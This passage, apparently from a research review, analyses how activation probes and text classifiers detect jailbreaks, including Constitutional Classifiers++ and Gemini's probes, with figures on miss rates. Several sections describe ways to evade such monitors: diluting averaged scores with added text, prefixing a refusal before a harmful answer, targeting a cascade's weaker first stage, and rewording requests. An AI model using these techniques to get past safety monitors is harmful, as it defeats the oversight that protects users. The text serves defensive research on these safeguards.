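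dependence = π_A + π_B − 1.

In this set, B answers every prompt that A refuses. If the two probes give the same scores because they respond only to the request, π_A = 0.7 means π_B = 0.3, and the result is zero. If each probe follows its own model's refusals, π_A and π_B could both be 0.7, and the result would be 0.4. A model's own probability of opening with a refusal scored 0.45 to 0.49.

Latent Guard depended less on refusal at the last instruction token, where activations mainly reflect harmfulness, than at the final marker, with scores of 0.04 and 0.23. Content labels also reduced dependence. On a set of reworded prompts, the score for linear probes at the final marker fell from about 0.25 with 100 content-labelled examples per class to about 0.12 with 2,000.

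However, the more independent probes caught fewer harmful prompts. At the same false-alarm rate as refusal, the probe trained on 100 examples per class caught 8 percentage points more harmful prompts than refusal, while the one trained on 2,000 caught 2.5 points fewer. The choice of layer involved a similar trade-off. At the final marker, probes on roughly the first 40% of layers were as independent of refusal as probes at the last instruction token, but probes on later layers depended on refusal more. No single-layer probe at either token was both independent of refusal and better than refusal at catching harmful prompts.

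An independent probe can still be a useful backstop if it catches prompts that refusal misses. But a developer who picks the token and layer with the best overall accuracy will tend to end up with a probe that reads refusal.

Mishra and colleagues tested only probes that read a single token. A probe can instead score every token and output the highest score. An adversarial suffix can't lower that maximum, because it leaves the request's activations unchanged. The developer also doesn't need to know where the request ends.

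If a probe averages its scores across tokens, an attacker can dilute the result by adding low-scoring text. For example, if ten tokens score 5 and 990 score −1, the average is −0.94. Using the maximum score avoids this dilution, but it offers no guarantee against other kinds of jailbreak, and a long harmless conversation gives the probe more chances to raise a false alarm.

### Separating a request's goal from its framing

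Another approach is to split the activation into parts before applying a probe. In *Hiding in Plain Text*, Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026) distinguish a prompt's goal, such as cheating in an online exam, from its framing, such as a film script about someone who cheats. They had GPT-4.1 write new framings for each goal and new goals for each framing. Together with the plain requests, these made 6,269 prompts.

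They then trained a small network that turns an activation into a goal vector and a framing vector. Its training minimises

contrastive loss + λ₁ × overlap + λ₂ × reconstruction error,

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the importance of the last two terms. The contrastive loss pulls two prompts' goal vectors together if the prompts share a goal and pushes them apart if they don't, and it treats framing vectors in the same way. The overlap is the average squared dot product between a prompt's goal and framing vectors. The reconstruction error measures how well a second network can recover the original activation from both vectors, which discourages the first network from discarding information.

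These pairs can replace the missing training examples without any record of the model's behaviour. A model often refuses a goal in one framing and answers it in another. If the goal vector stays the same in both cases, it can't depend much on refusal.

In practice, the two vectors only partly separate the goal from the framing. In Llama-3-8B, the goal accounts for 37% of the variation in the goal vector and the framing for 18%. In the framing vector, the goal accounts for almost as much of the variation (18%) as the framing does (22%). Farzam and colleagues deliberately allow some overlap because not every goal makes sense in every framing.

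The paper's detector, FrameShield, uses the framing vector to flag prompts whose framing is unusual compared with about 1,200 harmless ones. On the paper's dataset, the version that selects the best layer was 76% accurate with Llama-3-8B and 94% with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 75% and 66% for JBShield. FrameShield's output is unlikely to depend on refusal, but it could miss a plainly worded harmful request and flag a harmless request framed as an odd story. A developer who wants to detect harm should train a probe on the goal vector, using examples that put harmful and harmless goals in the same framings.

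### Reading the reply as well as the prompt

When a jailbreak works, the model starts to write harmful content, and each token it writes produces new activations. A probe that keeps reading activations during the reply can use this evidence, which exists only because refusal has failed. However, the user may receive part of the answer before the probe flags it.

Including replies also reverses the training confound. An exchange in which the model refuses a harmful request is labeled harmless, so signs of refusal are now associated with the harmless label. *Deep Research Agents Brings Deeper Harm* (2025) describes a probe trained on such data. The harmful training examples include dangerous questions with helpful answers from a version of Qwen3-8B with refusal removed, while the harmless ones include dangerous questions followed by refusals. The probe classified 91% of held-out examples correctly,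 but it could have done so partly by classifying any exchange with a refusal as harmless.

*When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang et al., 2026) reports that text classifiers learn to treat refusal as a sign that a reply is harmless. WildGuardMix, a widely used training set, contains 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts, all labelled "unharmful". When the researchers inserted a sentence of refusal into harmful replies, classifiers trained on such data sometimes reclassified the replies as harmless. An attacker could exploit the same weakness in a probe by getting the model to apologise before it answers. The probe's training data should therefore include replies that begin with a refusal and then give the harmful answer.

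### From representation re-use to Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ is a deployed system whose probe reads both the prompt and the reply. It grew out of the company's 2025 study of representation re-use. Cunningham and colleagues compared probes on Claude 3 Sonnet with text classifiers of several sizes to see whether the protected model's own computations could replace most of a separate text classifier.

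A probe that averaged activations over the whole prompt did worse than the smallest text classifier, because harmless text outweighed short dangerous passages in the average. A probe that used the highest value of a running average of token scores did much better. Its performance fell between that of a text classifier that used 2% as much compute as the protected model and that of one that used 9%.

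The study's test data included about 2,500 prompts from red-teamers, people who try to break a safeguard to test it. All of these prompts had produced a harmful response, but from Claude 3.5 models rather than the model whose activations the probe read. We therefore can't tell from the results whether a probe fails when its own model's refusal fails.

For the 2026 system, Cunningham and colleagues trained a linear probe on activations from every layer. The training data were exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, labeled by a text classifier that judges content against written rules. Each exchange has one label, but the probe must score it token by token while the model is still replying. The researchers made two changes to the training to address this mismatch.

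The first is logit smoothing, which averages the probe's logits (its raw scores before conversion to probabilities) over the last 16 tokens. If one token scores 10 and the other fifteen score −1, the average is about −0.3, so that one token doesn't make the exchange look harmful. In use, the system computes a running average instead, which needs less memory.

The other change is to weight the loss, the penalty that training tries to minimise. The weight on token t is

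weight = exp(z_t) / sum of exp(z_s) over all tokens s,

where z is the smoothed score. Suppose an exchange has smoothed scores of −2, 0 and 3 at three points. The weights are then under 1%, about 5% and about 95%. If the exchange is harmful, the weighted loss is 0.09, while a plain average would give 0.96. The probe pays almost nothing for rating the innocent opening as harmless. If the exchange is harmless, the weighted loss is 2.92 instead of 1.29, because the confident false alarm dominates. That suits a system in which one alarm can stop the whole reply.

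In the deployed system, the probe screens all traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and sends about 5.5% of it to a text classifier based on the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then computes

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × text classifier score.

For example, a probe score of 1 and a text classifier score of 5 give 2.8. But the text classifier runs only on exchanges that the probe escalates, so it can correct the probe only when the probe's score is at least mildly elevated. The 2025 study had already warned that attackers might exploit this by targeting the weaker first stage.

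### How much the ensemble improves

Cunningham and colleagues tested classifiers on about 7,000 red-teaming exchanges, with each classifier's threshold set to flag 0.1% of ordinary conversations. Used alone, a probe that read all layers allowed about 1.4% of attacks to succeed, close to the rate for the Haiku-based text classifier. Probes that read fewer layers did worse.

Combining the probe with that text classifier worked substantially better than either alone, and better than combining two text classifiers. The paper plots these success rates but doesn't give the numbers. Equal weights were close to optimal. The researchers chose the weights on the same exchanges they used for the comparison, which makes every ensemble look slightly better than it would on new attacks.

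The 1.4% may be a share of all 7,000 exchanges, including those in which Claude refused, rather than a share of the harmful answers. In that case, the probe missed about 98 harmful answers. If Claude gave harmful answers in 700 of the exchanges, for example, the probe would have missed 14% of them. The paper doesn't state how many exchanges contained a harmful answer.

Red-teamers also attacked complete systems. The table counts attacks that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

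| System | Compute relative to the older system | Serious jailbreaks found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system with separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One text classifier reading the exchange | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two text classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe plus text classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

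These figures come from the preprint. Its abstract and the ICLR 2026 proceedings version both report a 0.05% refusal rate and a 40-fold reduction in compute relative to the single text classifier. Another version of the abstract, on the conference's website, gives a 0.036% refusal rate and a 5.4-fold reduction, which match the results for the two text classifiers without a probe.

The system with the probe clearly uses less compute, but it is unclear whether it is more secure. If it were exactly as vulnerable as the two text classifiers in sequence, we would still expect at most one serious jailbreak in 198,000 attempts about half the time. Better refusal could also explain part of any difference, because the system with the probe protected Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the two text classifiers protected the older Claude Opus 4.

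### Are internal representations "much harder" to manipulate?

Anthropic's claim that internal representations are "much harder to manipulate" than outputs is plausible for the deployed probe. An attacker has to keep the probe's smoothed score low without seeing it, across the whole exchange, including while Claude writes out dangerous instructions.

But the attacker only has to lower one weighted sum of Claude's activations, and rewording a request can do that. Karne scored requests to Gemma-4-31B along a harmfulness direction, in standard deviations of the scores of harmless prompts. For the 344 requests that the model refused when they were blunt but answered when they were softer, the softer versions scored 3.8 standard deviations lower. In tests of JBShield, attacks that targeted the detector directly also suppressed its harm signal.

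The red-teaming tested the probe, the text classifier and Claude's refusal together, so it doesn't settle the question. A direct test would have attackers target the probe alone and refusal alone, with equal time and information for each.

Anthropic takes the relatively low correlation between the probe's scores and the text classifier's as a sign that the two complement each other. But a probe that only predicted refusal could also correlate weakly with the classifier, because a model's refusals differ from a text classifier's verdicts. Such a probe would make the ensemble look more diverse but wouldn't help with requests the model has no tendency to refuse.

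### Google's probes for Gemini

Google has also deployed probes, but they read only the prompt and look for cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues mainly wanted probes trained on short prompts to work on long ones, where a few harmful lines can sit among thousands of harmless tokens. In their MultiMax design, a small neural network processes each token's activation, each of several scoring heads takes its highest score across the tokens, and the probe adds up those scores. Adding a suffix can't lower the total, although MultiMax wasn't designed for that purpose.

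Their system also combines the probe with a language model, but differently from Anthropic's. The probe alone classifies prompts when its score is very low or very high, and a prompted Gemini model classifies the rest. Using the language model on fewer than 10% of prompts gave a lower miss rate than using it on all of them. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the language model, the combination made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost.

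These results don't show whether the probes fail when Gemini's refusal fails. Kramár and colleagues list nine error rates they want to reduce, but none is measured separately for prompts Gemini refuses and prompts it answers. They also say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence. These probes aren't run on the reply, so if they don't flag a prompt because it looks harmless, they can't catch a dangerous answer to it.

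### What a text classifier can and can't cover

Karne tested other probes and four text classifiers, and compared their misses on refused and answered requests. The Anthropic and Google tests did not make this comparison. The table gives the share of indirectly worded harmful requests that each detector missed when its threshold was set to flag 1% of ordinary prompts. The last column gives the conditional miss rate.

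| Detector | Reads | Missed when Gemma refused | Missed when Gemma answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Activations | 33% | 79% |
| Attention probe | Activations | 29% | 78% |
| Latent Guard | Activations | 34% | 76% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Text | 74% | 96% |
| Qwen3Guard | Text | 45% | 74% |
| WildGuard | Text | 37% | 53% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Text | 37% | 45% |

All three probes missed more than twice as many of the harmful requests that the model answered as of those it refused, so they tend to fail where refusal fails. Shared activations can't be the whole explanation, because every text classifier also did worse on the answered requests. Indirect wording makes harm harder for refusal, probes and text classifiers to detect. But the difference between answered and refused requests was much smaller for WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, which suggests that a good text classifier can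 catch some of what refusal and a probe both miss.

Combining detectors helped only a little in this test. Of the 344 reworded requests, the best single detector missed 153 and the best pair missed 108. But the pair raised more false alarms, and gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 116 when set to the pair's false-alarm rate. When Karne held false alarms at 1%, only one of the 21 pairs beat the best single detector, and only when he averaged their scores. In 15 of the 21 pairs, the two detectors missed the same requests more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

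Anthropic's ensemble may have done better than Karne's detectors because its probe and text classifier covered one narrow area, were trained on the same jailbreak-heavy data, and read the model's replies. A classifier for weapons questions can flag a request for a dangerous procedure whatever reason the user gives. Karne's detectors had to judge a wide range of harms from the prompt alone.

A text classifier is a good remedy for a probe that failed because it was detecting refusal. If the probe failed because the protected model decoded a disguised request without representing its harm, a text classifier helps only if it can also decode the disguise or has learned to flag unreadable text as suspicious. In its 2025 training data, Anthropic treated attempts to teach the model new ciphers as harmful in themselves.

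Persuasion is the hardest case, because it can make the request look harmless to every detector that reads the prompt. Mishra and colleagues gave three models 750 persuasive versions of harmful requests. Between 366 and 568 of these, depending on the model, produced no recognised refusal and got past both Latent Guard and Llama Guard 3. Fewer produced truly harmful answers, because some replies hedged or gave a sanitised version.

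A detector that reads the reply may catch harmful exchanges that a check on the request misses, since the answer may be openly dangerous even when the request sounds respectable. This won't always work. In one of these examples, the user asked how fraud works in order to prevent it, and Gemma-3-12B began to explain how people fabricate invoices. That explanation could help an auditor or a fraudster, and neither a probe nor a text classifier can distinguish the two from the exchange alone.
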